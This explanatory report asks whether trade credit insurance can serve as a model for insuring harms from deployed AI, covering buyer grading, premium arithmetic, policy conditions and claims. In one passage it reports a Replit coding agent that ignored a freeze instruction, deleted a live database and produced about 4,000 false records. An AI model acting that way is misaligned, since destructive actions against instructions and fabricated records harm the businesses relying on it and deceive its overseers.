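# Trade credit insurance as a precedent for insuring harms from deployed AI

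## What is trade credit insurance, and why compare it with AI insurance?

Trade credit insurance covers businesses that sell on credit against customers who do not pay. Suppose a furniture maker delivers €100,000 of chairs to a hotel chain and allows it 60 days to pay. The hotel chain is the buyer, and the furniture maker is the seller and, once it buys insurance, the policyholder. Until the buyer pays, the seller has only an unsecured claim, and if the buyer goes bankrupt on day 45, the seller has to seek repayment alongside the other creditors. A credit insurer takes on most of that risk for a fee. According to Atradius' *What is underwriting in credit insurance?* (2025), a guide from one of the big credit insurers, the policy covers a buyer's insolvency, its prolonged failure to pay ("protracted default") and, on export sales, political risk.

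The insurer sets a credit limit for each buyer, which is the most it will cover on that buyer at any one time. It pays only a share of any covered loss, called the insured percentage. With a limit of €80,000 and an insured percentage of 90%, the furniture maker would receive €72,000 if the buyer paid none of the €100,000 invoice.

The hotel chain knows its own cash position and has good reason to keep bad news from its suppliers. The furniture maker knows how promptly the chain has paid it and whether its orders have grown, among other things about their dealings, but it cannot normally see what the chain owes to its bank or its laundry. The insurer reads accounts, court filings and credit ratings. It also has payment records from many other suppliers that hold credit limits on the same buyer, which the seller could hardly get for itself. According to Atradius, a company short of cash keeps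 paying its important suppliers on time for longer than its unimportant ones, so an insurer that hears from both can spot the shortage early. The seller can also misread what it does see. A sudden jump in orders looks like good news to the furniture maker, but Atradius' underwriters (the staff who decide which risks to accept, and on what terms) treat it as a possible sign of distress.

So the insurer often knows more about the buyer than the policyholder does. In most insurance it is the other way round. Drivers, for example, know more about their own driving than their insurers do. A refused or reduced credit limit is therefore useful in itself, as a warning that the buyer may not pay. The buyer doesn't sign the policy, but a lower limit can lead its suppliers to offer it less credit. ICISA, the International Credit Insurance & Surety Association, reminds its members that their decisions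 affect buyers as well as policyholders.

### Some insurance vocabulary

The price of a policy, called the premium, is normally divided into the expected loss and a loading for capital, administration and profit. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for guaranteeing transactions by AI agents (AI systems that plan and take actions with little human oversight), uses the same division. The expected loss depends on the chance of a loss, the exposure and the severity. Exposure is the amount, or the volume of activity, that could give rise to a loss. In this example, it is the unpaid €100,000 invoice. Severity is the cost of a loss once it has happened. If the hotel chain fails and its creditors eventually recover 30 cents on the euro, the severity is €70,000. With a 1 percent chance of failure, and leaving aside the credit limit and the insured percentage, the expected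 loss is €700.

An insurer's loss ratio is its claims divided by its premiums over a period. ICISA members wrote €9 billion of trade credit premiums in 2025 and paid €3.2 billion in claims, a ratio of about 36 percent. This ratio is rough because some claims paid in one year relate to sales made the year before. It also excludes running costs, which for a credit insurer include the cost of gathering information.

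An insurer that knows less than its policyholders faces two recurring problems. The first is adverse selection: when the insurer cannot tell risks apart, the riskiest applicants tend to be the most eager to buy cover. Suppose 100 sellers ask for a policy. Fifty have sound customers and expected losses of €1,000 a year each, and fifty have shaky customers and expected losses of €5,000 each. An insurer that cannot distinguish them needs an average of €3,000 from each just to cover claims. The sellers with sound customers see that this is three times their expected loss and decline. The insurer then collects €3,000 from each remaining seller and pays out €5,000 on average. It can raise the price to €5,000, but the sellers with sound customers stay uninsured.

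Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once insurance covers a loss. A fully insured furniture maker has less reason to ask why a hotel chain suddenly wants twice as many chairs. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that the size of the problem depends mainly on the amount of cover. Trout's remedies include leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, setting premiums individually and monitoring what policyholders do. Trout also argues that insurers' prevention efforts can sometimes more than offset moral hazard, chiefly where businesses were taking too little care to begin with.

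Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, which passes part of their risk to other insurers. This lets them write larger policies and protects them when many claims arrive together. Accumulation risk is the risk that one cause will produce losses under many policies at once. In trade credit, the obvious example is a recession that bankrupts thousands of buyers.

### Origin and size

Bonajuto Paris Sanguinetti, an Italian, published a theory of insurance against bankruptcy losses in 1839, and in 1849 the Banque Mallet Frères in France became the first to sell trade credit insurance. Four other Paris banks soon followed. *What is trade credit insurance?* (2018) reports that all of them gave it up, partly because banking and insurance were legally separated and partly because they had lost money supporting their policyholders' late-paying buyers. British property and casualty insurers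 were covering credit by the middle of the century, and the business spread to continental Europe towards its end. The 2018 history dates the oldest surviving specialist, an American firm, to 1893, while Allianz Trade gives 1883 for an American credit insurer that it later absorbed. Allianz Trade's British, French, Italian and Belgian forerunners all date from between 1918 and 1929.

ICISA's members insure €3.6 trillion of exposure, according to their 2025 figures. Their €9 billion in premiums comes to about €2.50 for every €1,000 insured. At that rate, a single total loss uses up the premiums on 400 exposures of the same size, so insurers survive only if they are right about nearly all the buyers they accept. ICISA estimates that the whole market, including public insurers, supported about 15 percent of world trade in 2024, some €9.25 trillion, for about €16 billion in premiums. It adds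 that good data are scarce and that the estimate rests on assumptions and proxies.

### The AI side

Now suppose a travel company, the deployer, puts an AI agent on its website to handle bookings and refunds. The agent runs on a model that another company, the model provider, trained and operates. The travel company can test the agent and watch what it does, but it cannot inspect the model. Then the agent gives a customer wrong information, and the customer loses money and sues.

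Such things happen. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, give the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist and which had to honor it. They also cite a coding agent from the software company Replit that, under instructions to freeze all changes, deleted a live database and generated about 4,000 false records. In the first case the loss was a legal liability to a customer, and in the second it fell on the business using the agent. (Their report, with contributors from insurers, AI companies and universities, comes out of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and so has an interest in the market growing.)

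The furniture maker chose to sell to the hotel chain, but a third group of victims made no such choice and has no counterpart in a credit policy. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated car and a person who appears in a deepfake never entered a transaction, so they had no chance to check whom they were dealing with.

But the deployer resembles the seller in carrying counterparty risk, the risk that a party the policyholder depends on will fail to perform. The deployer can recover little of its losses from the model provider. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report by Gregory Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap its liability at whatever the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Other providers offer similar terms, with an exception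 for intellectual property claims. A deployer that pays $50,000 a year in fees and faces a $2 million defamation judgment could recover at most $50,000 from the provider.

Credit insurers have long sold cover on companies that their policyholders cannot see into. Could insurers do the same for AI systems?

The main obstacle is that the insurer usually knows less than the model provider, which knows most about the model, and the deployer, which knows how its own business uses it. A mid-2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which Allen quotes, found that insurers were "remote to insureds' use of AI" and collected little data on it during underwriting. Economic theory since the 1970s predicts that cover shrinks or disappears where insurers cannot verify what applicants know. A credit insurer avoids much of this problem because it forms its own view of the buyer from many suppliers'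 experience.

An insurer of AI might build something similar. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so an insurer with a few hundred policyholders could observe the same models in many businesses, much as a credit insurer monitors one hotel chain through the furniture maker, laundry and brewer that supply it. The credit insurer Atradius also reviews credit limits regularly and adjusts them as news comes in. This practice would suit AI, since Trout and colleagues warn that a policyholder's risk can change materially before an ordinary policy comes up for renewal. They report that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months.

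But the analogy is imperfect. A hotel chain's bankruptcy affects all its suppliers, while the same model can do harm at one deployer and none at another with better safeguards, so experience with one policyholder may not apply nearly as well to the next. An invoice also states the sum at risk and its due date, whereas the size and timing of AI losses are not known in advance. Those losses have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars in the Air Canada case to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle copyright claims. Reliance on a few models also creates accumulation risk, because one defect could affect thousands of policyholders at once.

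### The usual precedents

People who write about AI insurance usually compare it with something other than trade credit insurance, most often cyber insurance, which covers losses such as data breaches and ransomware. Allen calls cyber insurance the "dominant industry mental model" for AI. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends cyber insurers' practice of asking companies detailed questions about their safeguards and charging less when the safeguards are good.

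Electrical fire is another common precedent. Insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test and certify electrical equipment, and came to use its mark to decide whether to insure a building's equipment at all. Writers worried about catastrophe tend to prefer the precedent of nuclear power, which is insured in layers under American law. As Trout and colleagues describe it, conventional insurers pay the first $500 million or so of a disaster, the nuclear industry collectively pays roughly the next $13 billion, and the government backs both.

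Of these, electrical fire is the closest to trade credit, since factory owners did not make their own wiring and relied on someone else to judge it. But a certificate only approves a product, while a credit limit sets how much the insurer will cover on one named company, and the insurer can change that amount when the company's condition changes. This difference could matter a good deal for AI systems, because providers and deployers keep altering them.

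There seems to be no full study of trade credit insurance as a model for AI cover, only passing remarks and work on related ideas. David Lien, in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurance's Key Role for AI Agents*, writes that an insurer able to price an agent's behavior in effect gives it a "Credit Certificate", but does not discuss how credit insurers work. Hua and colleagues compare their scheme with performance bonds, malpractice insurance, escrow and clearinghouses, but not with trade credit insurance. The OECD post draws a warning from financial guarantee insurance, a relative of credit insurance that protects investors against default on securities. Before 2008, financial guarantee insurers backed mortgage products whose risks they could not properly assess. When credit insurers discuss AI, they tend to mean their own use of it. In ICISA's summer 2025 survey, 41 percent of credit insurance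 respondents already used AI in their business.

The closest thing to a worked comparison comes from bank regulation. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the formula banks use to estimate expected losses on loans, which multiplies the probability of default by the share of the debt lost in a default and the amount outstanding. For an AI agent, they substitute the probability of a harmful action, the severity of the harm and its "blast radius", or how far it reaches. They then show mathematically that when many agents share one model, adding more agents never brings the expected loss in the worst cases below a certain floor, because diversification cannot remove the risk the agents share. Their numbers are illustrative, and they have not yet fitted their risk model to real data.

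Nagaraj and Lee still start from a bank, which lends its own money and chooses its own borrowers. In trade credit insurance, the policyholder chooses its customers and decides whether to give them credit, and the insurer covers the resulting debts. An insurer of AI deployers is in much the same position, because its policyholders pick the models and decide what to use them for.

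## How do credit insurers price a buyer's risk of not paying?

A new policyholder first gives the insurer a list of the businesses it sells to on credit. According to *Buyer risk underwriting in trade credit insurance* (2018), a chapter in an industry handbook, the list includes each buyer's name, registration number and address, the credit limit the policyholder wants, and any guarantees already in place. The insurer rates the buyers, decides how much to cover on each, and monitors them while the policy runs. It also uses the ratings to estimate the claims it will have to pay, and uses that estimate to calculate the premium.

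Three companies do most of this work. *Credit Insurance Market 2026* (2026), a survey by the insurance broker AU Group, estimates that Allianz Trade has 30 percent of the world market, Atradius 22 percent and Coface 14 percent, excluding China's state-owned insurer.

### What the insurer can see

Credit insurers look first at the buyer's accounts. In Allianz Trade's *Making the grade* (2023), the underwriter Ope Farinloye says the insurer checks whether revenue is growing, how quickly the buyer could turn its assets into cash, how much it has borrowed and on what security, and whether it can pay the interest. Underwriters also ask who runs the business and how experienced they are.

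Insurers get some buyers' accounts from public registers, such as Companies House in Britain, and others from the buyers themselves. Allianz Trade's *Building a network of creditworthy partners* lists among the insurer's sources the detailed balance sheets that companies share to keep or raise their credit limits.

The insurer also buys data from credit agencies, collects bank references, and knows which companies its own debt collectors are chasing. It searches the web automatically for bankruptcy filings, debt restructurings and unusual departures of senior managers. According to Allianz Trade's *Elevating trade credit insurance with data driven insights*, its local analysts talk to the companies they assess and notice changes of management or strategy that software would miss. It is hard to judge from outside how much these impressions matter, since the insurers' descriptions are also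 advertisements. Coface describes its score as fully automated and free of subjective bias on one page and as "human-reviewed" on another.

The insurer's payment records come partly from policyholders' reports of overdue invoices. Atradius requires these reports, and a policyholder that doesn't promptly report an overdue account may lose its right to claim. Suppose the laundry that supplies the hotel chain reports that the chain is 30 days late paying an invoice. The insurer can lower the chain's grade and reduce the cover it offers the furniture maker and the brewer on future deliveries, even though the chain has paid both of them on time.

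Pooling suppliers' reports on a buyer adds more when the insurer covers more of that buyer's suppliers. *Statistical Learning of Trade Credit Insurance Network Data* (Yoo, Tseung and Fung, 2025) analyzes six years of records from an Asian insurer, the largest in its country's domestic market. In 2020 its policies covered 55,389 trading connections between sellers and 34,544 buyers. That averages about 1.6 connections per buyer, so the insurer would have heard from only one supplier about many of them. A few businesses had a great many connections, and for those the pooled reports must be much more informative.

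Yoo and colleagues then built a statistical model to predict which connections would lead to a claim. The model uses the standard facts about each business, such as its age, size and industry, along with how many insured connections it has and how well connected its trading partners are. It predicted claims better than the benchmark models did. The insurer itself used the shared information more crudely, by never again allowing anyone to insure sales to a buyer that had defaulted, so one supplier's claim ended the cover for all the others.

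### What stays hidden

Many private companies publish little financial information. Farinloye notes that only certain companies have to publish a profit and loss account, and for the rest underwriters work out what they can from the balance sheet. Accounts are also out of date when they appear. A British private company has nine months to file, so its figures for a year ending in December may not appear until the following September. Payment reports help fill these gaps, but only for buyers whose suppliers are insured. Allianz Trade offers grades on 289 million companies but has only some 75,000 clients, so it is unlikely to have its own payment records on more than a small share of those companies.

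Concealed debts are even harder to detect. If a buyer leaves a loan out of its accounts, the insurer won't find it by analysing them, and a buyer that secretly borrows to pay its suppliers on time will have an excellent payment record until the borrowing stops. The insurer also gets no reports from suppliers that are uninsured or insured with a competitor.

Allianz Trade counts missing financial information against a buyer. On its scale, which runs from 1 for the strongest companies to 10 for those that have failed, limited financial transparency can put a buyer at 7, alongside companies showing the first signs of distress. This penalizes a healthy family firm that prefers to keep its accounts private, but it also gives the firm a reason to disclose them and protects the insurer against firms that have something to hide.

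### From a grade to a probability

The other two insurers, Atradius and Coface, use different scales. Atradius rates buyers from 1 to 100, with 100 for those already in default, and uses separate models for different places and kinds of buyer. Coface's scale runs in the opposite direction to its competitors', from 10 for the safest companies to 0 for insolvent ones. All three scales are meant to forecast default over the next 12 months. Underwriters can depart from them, and Atradius' *The power to predict* describes the company's rating as only one of many factors in a decision about a limit.

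To produce a score, Coface combines a scorecard, whose fixed rules it adjusts for each country, with a machine-learning model trained on past claims and payment behavior. Coface also publishes the default probability that belongs to each score:

| Coface score | Description | Chance of default within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Highest financial stability | 0% |
| 9 | Strong financial position | 0.05% |
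| 8 | Financial stability | 0.15% |
| 7 | Above-average stability | 0.4% |
| 6 | Average stability | 0.7% |
| 5 | Below-average performance | 1.3% |
| 4 | Significant weaknesses | 2% |
| 3 | Financial difficulties | 4% |
| 2 | Critical financial situation | 10% |
| 1 | Pre-insolvency indicators | 25% |
| 0 | Default or insolvency | 100% |

A one-grade drop in a buyer's rating raises the chance of default much more near the bottom of the scale. Falling from 7 to 6 adds 0.3 percentage points, while falling from 2 to 1 adds 15. An insurer needs a long record of failures to estimate these probabilities. An insurer of AI harms would have few past claims, so it would have to estimate them another way.

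If Coface's probabilities are accurate, about 13 in every 1,000 companies with a score of 5 should default within a year. Coface can check this against its own records and presumably does, but none of the three insurers seems to publish such a comparison. Coface says it uses the Gini coefficient, which measures how well a score ranks companies, but doesn't give the value. The coefficient is 0 for a score no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Even a high value wouldn't show that the probabilities are accurate, because a score can rank companies perfectly while every probability attached to it is half what it should be. Coface also says that its risk committee reviews the score and the French financial regulator audits it.

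Others who grade companies are more open than credit insurers. France's central bank, for example, publishes a yearly check of its company ratings (Banque de France, 2025). It counts how many of the companies it had rated by December 31 defaulted over the periods that followed. It leaves out companies whose accounts it has not analyzed, so the check provides little evidence about the most opaque firms.

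The credit bureau Creditsafe (2025) reports that the rate of bad outcomes under its new Danish scores ranges from 0.01 percent in the best of four bands to 10.2 percent in the worst. The worst band contains 22 percent of the companies and, on these figures, about three quarters of the bad outcomes. Creditsafe reports that the scores also performed acceptably on data from outside the period used to build them. However, Creditsafe was evaluating its own scores, and it is not an insurer.

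Trade credit insurance is well over a century old, but there is very little public evidence on how well its central tool, the insurer's grades, works. Academic research doesn't fill the gap. Yoo and colleagues found very few earlier attempts to model or price trade credit insurance, and believe theirs is the first study to apply statistical learning to real claims at the level of individual businesses. However, they tested their own model and not the insurer's grades.

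### The expected loss on a policy

Maheswaran Sudagar, an actuary at the insurer Crum & Forster, sets out the next step in Actuarial Review's *Let's Talk about Trade Credit Insurance*. The insurer uses the same three-part formula as banks do for loans. Sudagar's last term, the share of the debt lost, combines two things, what creditors fail to recover and what the policy leaves with the policyholder. Separating them gives

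**expected loss = exposure × default probability × share not recovered × insured percentage**

The exposure is whatever the buyers owe when they default. An insurer can track it month by month or assume that policyholders use a long-term average of 60 percent of their limits. The share of this debt that is lost ranges from 20 percent with good collateral to 100 percent with none. Policyholders usually bear 10 to 20 percent of a loss, so the insurer covers 80 to 90 percent.

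If an American furniture maker sells $20 million a year on 60-day terms, its customers owe it 60 days' worth of sales on an average day, which is $20 million × 60/365, or about $3.29 million. This is the exposure, because a customer that fails has already paid for its earlier purchases and owes only its unpaid invoices. Using the full $20 million would make the expected loss about six times the correct figure.

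Now suppose the insurer grades the customers on Coface's scale. Customers with a score of 7 owe 40 percent of the money, those with a 6 owe 35 percent, those with a 5 owe 15 percent, and those with a 3 owe the last 10 percent. Weighting each default probability by its share of the debt gives

(40% × 0.4%) + (35% × 0.7%) + (15% × 1.3%) + (10% × 4%) = 1%

The weakest customers owe a tenth of the money and account for 40 percent of the expected defaults. Actuarial Review describes insurers as setting the final premium from a weighted average risk score. With a scale like Coface's, they would have to convert the scores into default probabilities before averaging them. The average score here is 5.95, and a score of 6 corresponds to a default probability of 0.7 percent, so an insurer that averaged the scores directly would underestimate its losses by 30 percent.

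If creditors fail to recover 80 percent of what defaulting customers owe, and the policy covers 90 percent of the loss, then

$3.29 million × 1% × 80% × 90% ≈ $23,700 a year

The exposure is the figure most likely to be too low. Companies in trouble tend to pay late, and some also order more, so they owe more than the average customer by the time they fail. If the failing customers owe 90 days' worth of sales instead of 60, the expected loss rises to about $35,500.

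### From expected loss to premium

Grades describe the buyers, but two sellers with identical buyers can have different losses if one chases an unpaid invoice after a week and the other after three months. Insurers therefore also look at the seller's past losses, the age of its unpaid invoices and its procedures for granting credit. Allianz Trade says a poor record doesn't necessarily raise the premium, since good prospects for the seller's industry can outweigh it.

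Insurers also have a statistical reason not to rely too heavily on one policyholder's history. Of the policies that Yoo and colleagues studied, 5.7 percent produced a claim. If that is the yearly rate, an average policyholder has about a three-in-four chance of going five years without a claim, so a clean record is weak evidence of careful selling. An actuary would normally give the policyholder's own record part of the weight and the grades the rest. If the furniture maker has claimed an average of $40,000 a year and the insurer gives this a weight of 30 percent, the expected loss becomes 0.7 × $23,700 + 0.3 × $40,000, or about $28,600.

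Some contracts adjust the price afterwards. In its accounts, Atradius mentions bonus-malus arrangements, under which the policyholder pays less after good results and more after bad ones. Recent claims data are incomplete, so an insurer that counted only the claims it had already received would charge too little. Most of the claims in the Asian data arrived within three years of the policy's start, but many were still unreported at the end of 2019, when an insurer would have been setting prices for 2020.

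Insurers then add a loading for running costs, capital and profit. In Atradius' credit insurance business, which also covers instalment credit, running costs were 35.7 percent of revenue in 2025 and claims were 40.7 percent. According to Actuarial Review, capital requirements are slightly higher than usual because the debts are unsecured and losses rise and fall with the economy.

Without the adjustment for past claims, an insurer aiming for a 50 percent loss ratio would charge the furniture maker $23,700 ÷ 0.5, or about $47,300, which is 0.24 percent of sales. If its running costs are in line with Atradius', it spends about $16,900 of the premium on them and has $6,800 left for reinsurance, capital and profit. If defaults ran a third above expectations for a year, the extra claims would use up all of that remainder.

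The policyholder's total bill is a little higher than the premium. Atradius charges separately for checking buyers. It collected €150.8 million in these fees in 2025, equal to about 6.5 percent of its premiums. At that rate, the furniture maker would pay another $3,100.

### How the example compares with published rates

Allianz Trade puts the usual premium at around 0.25 percent of sales and says that a company with sales of $20 million would typically pay less than $50,000. Its *Trade Credit Insurance* gives a looser figure, below 0.5 percent of turnover in many cases.

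The match shows that the formula gives a sensible answer with plausible inputs, but not that those inputs are correct. A default probability of 0.8 percent with nothing recovered produces the same premium as a probability of 1 percent with a fifth recovered, and only claims data could distinguish the two.

AU Group divides each insurer's revenue by the total amount insured, not by its policyholders' sales, so its figures look similar to prices given as a percentage of sales but aren't directly comparable. It finds 0.26 to 0.32 percent for the three big insurers in 2025. If the furniture maker's customers use 60 percent of their limits, those limits total about $5.5 million, and its premium is 0.86 percent of them, roughly three times the insurers' average. The published figures don't show why. Policyholders may ask for much higher limits than their buyers normally need, to leave room for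 big orders, or the example may assume weaker buyers than the big insurers usually cover, since large and sound companies probably take up a good part of their limits.

### Loss ratios in ordinary years

The insurers' 2025 results show what they paid out in a year without a crisis. The combined ratio is claims plus running costs as a percentage of premiums, so a ratio under 100 percent means a profit before investment income.

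| Insurer | Loss ratio, 2025 | Combined ratio, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allianz Trade | 54.7% | 81.7% |
| Atradius | 38.9% | 77.7% |
| Coface | 40.3% | 73.1% |

The Allianz Trade figures come from AU Group and the others from the companies' own reports. The figures are not strictly comparable because Coface (2026) gives its ratio after reinsurance, while Atradius gives its ratio before reinsurance and counts the fees for checking buyers as revenue. Coface's ratio before reinsurance was 37.5 percent, and Atradius's claims were 41.4 percent of premiums alone.

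Actuarial Review puts the usual loss ratio for policies covering a seller's whole turnover in the low to mid 50s, which is close to Allianz Trade's ratio but well above the other two insurers'. For the furniture maker, Allianz Trade's ratio would give a premium of about $43,300 (0.22 percent of sales), and Atradius' ratio would give about $60,900 (0.30 percent). AU Group estimates that insurers start to lose money at a loss ratio of about 70 percent. All three were well below that in 2025, though loss ratios can rise quickly in a recession.

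Premium rates fell in 2025 even though, according to AU Group, insolvencies rose 6 percent worldwide. Coface's rates fell by 1.6 percent that year and, according to Reinsurance News, by another 1.3 percent in the first half of 2026. AU Group attributes the decline partly to competition between insurers but mostly to prevention. Insurers now monitor buyers almost continuously, and they reduce or cancel cover on them sooner and more often.

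This changes the meaning of the default probability in the formula. A 1 percent chance of default over 12 months would be the insurer's risk if it had to keep the same cover in place for 12 months, but it usually doesn't. Because Atradius can withdraw its limits on buyers, it treats most of its credit insurance, for accounting purposes, as running only to the end of the month plus a notice period. It can avoid part of the loss when it foresees a default, so it pays in full mainly for unexpected defaults. A low loss ratio is therefore poor evidence that the grades are accurate a year ahead, since an insurer with mediocre grades could report the same ratio if it reacted quickly enough to late payments.

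A few big failures can still cause a credit insurer unexpected losses. In the first half of 2026, Coface's loss ratio after reinsurance was down to 37.4 percent. Recamara (2026) reported in *Coface steps up credit limit cuts as large claims return* that by November, Coface's net income for the first nine months had fallen 11.8 percent to €155.5 million, and the company was cutting more of its credit limits on buyers.

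## What do credit insurers demand for cover?

Besides paying the premium, the furniture maker must accept a long list of conditions. Many of them exist because the insurer cannot see how carefully the furniture maker picks its customers or how hard it chases them for money. Insurers publish some of their contracts, including QBE's *Comprehensive Losses Occurring (EU) Trade Credit Insurance Policy* (2021) and a sample of Atradius's Modula policy for Australia and New Zealand.

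### Which sales the insurer covers

If the furniture maker could choose which customers to insure, it would choose the ones that worried it. Credit insurers avoid this adverse selection by covering all of a seller's customers. Most Atradius policies work this way, according to the company's *Global Policy Support Pack*, a guide for policyholders. The policyholder must declare all its sales, including those already paid for when it fills in the form. Otherwise it could wait to see who paid and buy cover only for the rest. Some insurers cover a single buyer or a few large ones, as Legal Guide's *Credit Insurance* explains, but they then have to consider whether the seller picked those buyers because they are risky.

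The credit limit on each buyer caps the insurer's loss if that buyer fails. The seller may sell above the limit, as Trade Treasury Payments points out, but it bears the extra risk itself. As the buyer pays, it frees up room under the limit for new sales. If the hotel chain owes €100,000 against its limit of €80,000 and then pays its oldest invoice, for €30,000, the remaining €70,000 all falls within the limit.

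A policyholder may have to pay premium even on sales that exceed a buyer's credit limit and so aren't covered. In *Prakruthi Products Pvt. Ltd. Versus Export Credit Guarantee Corporation Of India Ltd* (2026), an Indian exporter had shipped 4.2 million rupees of turmeric extract to a British buyer with a credit limit of 1 million. The state-owned insurer, ECGC, had charged premium on the full value, and the exporter argued that ECGC had therefore accepted the full risk. Chief Justice Bakhru of the Karnataka High Court held that ECGC owed only 1 million. The exporter's staff had forgotten to apply for a higher limit, though they had obtained increases for other buyers five times before.

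Checking a buyer that owes €3,000 can easily cost more than the premium. Insurers therefore let policyholders set small limits themselves, known as discretionary limits, under agreed rules. Atradius accepts the seller's own record of the buyer's payments over the previous 12 months, or three good references from other suppliers. QBE requires the seller to record each limit in writing and justify it with information no more than 12 months old. The discretionary limit caps the cover even when the evidence would support more. In an example from Allianz Trade's *Understanding discretionary limits*, a seller holds a credit report that supports £25,000 of credit but has only £10,000 of cover, because that is its discretionary limit.

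Any decision by Atradius, including a limit of zero, overrides the limit a seller has set, so that the seller cannot use its own limit to get round a refusal. ECGC pays no more than two claims under some of its rules for limits set by sellers.

### What the policyholder has to bear

An insured percentage below 100 gives the policyholder a reason to turn away bad customers. QBE and Atradius both forbid the policyholder to insure its own share elsewhere, because that would remove this incentive. They also require it to take as much care as if it had no insurance, but an insurer would have trouble proving how the policyholder would have behaved uninsured. Bearing ten percent of every loss probably does more to make the policyholder careful than this requirement does.

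Some policies also have a deductible, an amount the policyholder bears before the insurer pays anything. It spares the insurer small claims that cost more to handle than they are worth, and the policyholder gets a lower premium in return.

A yearly cap limits what the insurer pays in total under one policy. Atradius sets the cap at a fixed amount or a multiple of the year's premium, whichever is higher. With a multiple of 30, the American furniture maker that paid a $47,300 premium would have a cap of about $1.4 million, unless the fixed amount was higher. Its customers owe it $3.29 million on an average day. If a recession bankrupted most of them, the $1.4 million cap would cover less than half of that total, even if every customer was within its credit limit.

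### Late payers and inspections

The seller is usually the first to know that a buyer has missed a payment, but it may prefer to keep quiet because the insurer could respond by cutting the limit on a valued customer. Policies therefore set deadlines for reporting overdue invoices. They normally allow a grace period first, called the maximum extension period, because many sound companies pay a few weeks late. Once it ends, a QBE policyholder has 14 days to report the debt and an Atradius policyholder has 30. Both must report more serious signs of trouble, such as a bounced check, without waiting for the grace period to end.

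Cover for new deliveries to that buyer also stops when the grace period ends. Without this rule, a seller could keep supplying a failing customer at the insurer's expense, perhaps hoping that more stock would help it recover. The furniture maker can still send more chairs, but at its own risk. Cover resumes for later deliveries once the buyer pays the overdue invoice. Addleshaw Goddard's *The Life-Cycle of a Credit Insurance Claim*, a guide by lawyers who act for policyholders, warns them about these "automatic stoppage" clauses.

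If the buyer fails to pay without going bankrupt, the insurer imposes a waiting period, usually six months from the due date. This separates late payers from those that won't pay at all, and gives the seller time to collect.

Insurers also rely on the seller's internal rules. The furniture maker might tell its insurer that it suspends deliveries to any customer whose payment is 30 days late, even though its sales staff routinely make exceptions. QBE makes the seller's credit procedures part of the contract and can demand to see relevant documents at any time. Atradius can appoint an auditor to check what the policyholder has told it.

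### What the policy leaves out

QBE and Atradius exclude much the same things. Their policies don't give reasons, but most are easy to infer:

| Usual exclusion | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| Debts the buyer disputes | The goods may be faulty, which is the seller's responsibility |
| Sales to related companies | The seller could influence whether they pay |
| Sales above the credit limit | The insurer has not accepted that part of the risk |
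| Sales after the insurer withdraws the limit, or to a buyer the seller knows is insolvent | The seller could have avoided the loss by not delivering |
| Longer payment terms than the policy allows | More can go wrong before the buyer pays |
| Sales to private individuals | The insurer's grades are for businesses |
| Sales to public bodies | Many of them cannot go bankrupt |
| Losses from the seller's own breach of contract or law | Cover would reward carelessness |

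Disputes probably cause the most trouble, because a buyer that is short of cash has a reason to find fault with the goods. The insurer won't pay until the seller has resolved the dispute in its own favor, in court if necessary. But Atradius keeps covering new deliveries while the buyer disputes only part of what it owes.

The QBE and Atradius policies also exclude losses from war and government action. Sellers can buy cover for these political risks separately or as an extension.

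### One claim from start to finish

Suppose the furniture maker has an Atradius policy with a limit of €80,000 on the hotel chain and an insured percentage of 90%. The dates below come from an example in the Atradius guide, which counts every month as 30 days.

On January 1 the furniture maker delivers €70,000 of chairs and sends an invoice payable in 30 days. The chain misses the due date, February 1. The policy allows a 60-day grace period, during which new deliveries are still covered. The grace period ends on April 1 with the invoice still unpaid. On April 10 the furniture maker sends another €20,000 of chairs because the chain's purchasing manager has promised to pay the following week. He doesn't pay, and the policy doesn't cover the April delivery.

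The furniture maker has until May 1 to report the debt. It must also try to collect the money, and under most policies it needs the insurer's consent to give the chain another year to pay. Clifford Chance's *The Claim Game* (2025), a briefing for policyholders, adds that many policies forbid the seller to tell the buyer about the insurance. Presumably insurers fear that the buyer would then feel less pressure to pay.

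Atradius could pay on August 1 at the earliest, six months after the due date. The furniture maker submits the invoice, proof of delivery and its correspondence with the chain. The burden of proof is on the policyholder, so missing delivery notes can cost it money. Atradius promises to decide within 30 days of receiving everything it needs. QBE would also require a court judgment against the chain for any undisputed debt above £5,000, and getting one could take much longer.

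The chain owes €90,000, of which €70,000 is insured. This is less than the credit limit, so the insurer pays

€70,000 × 90% = €63,000

The furniture maker bears the other €27,000, made up of its €7,000 share of the insured debt and the €20,000 for the April chairs.

QBE and Atradius both apply a buyer's payments to the oldest invoice first. If the chain had paid €20,000 in May, the insured debt would have fallen to €50,000 and the insurer's payment to €45,000. The furniture maker would have preferred to count the money against the uninsured April delivery, which would have remained unpaid.

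Under the Atradius policy, the insurer and the policyholder divide any money that arrives after the loss date in proportion to their losses. The insurer has borne 70 percent of the €90,000 loss, so if the chain pays €18,000 in December, the insurer gets €12,600 and the furniture maker €5,400. Legal Guide describes a harsher arrangement in which the insurer takes everything until it has recovered the whole claim, so the furniture maker would get none of the €18,000.

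### What a late report can cost

Now suppose the furniture maker reports the debt two months late. A debt collector could have recovered €30,000 from the chain in May, but by July the money is gone. With a prompt report, the insured loss would have been €40,000 and the claim €36,000.

The Atradius policy says only that a breach "may entitle us to reduce or refuse to pay any claim". One clause in QBE's policy lets the insurer reduce a payment by the amount the policyholder's breach added to it, so here it would pay €36,000 instead of €63,000. But QBE also makes prompt reporting a condition of paying any claim, and a policyholder that misses the deadline has to show that the delay did not increase the risk of the claim. The furniture maker can't show that, so it might get nothing. A similar policy reproduced by Legal Guide doesn't offer this defense.

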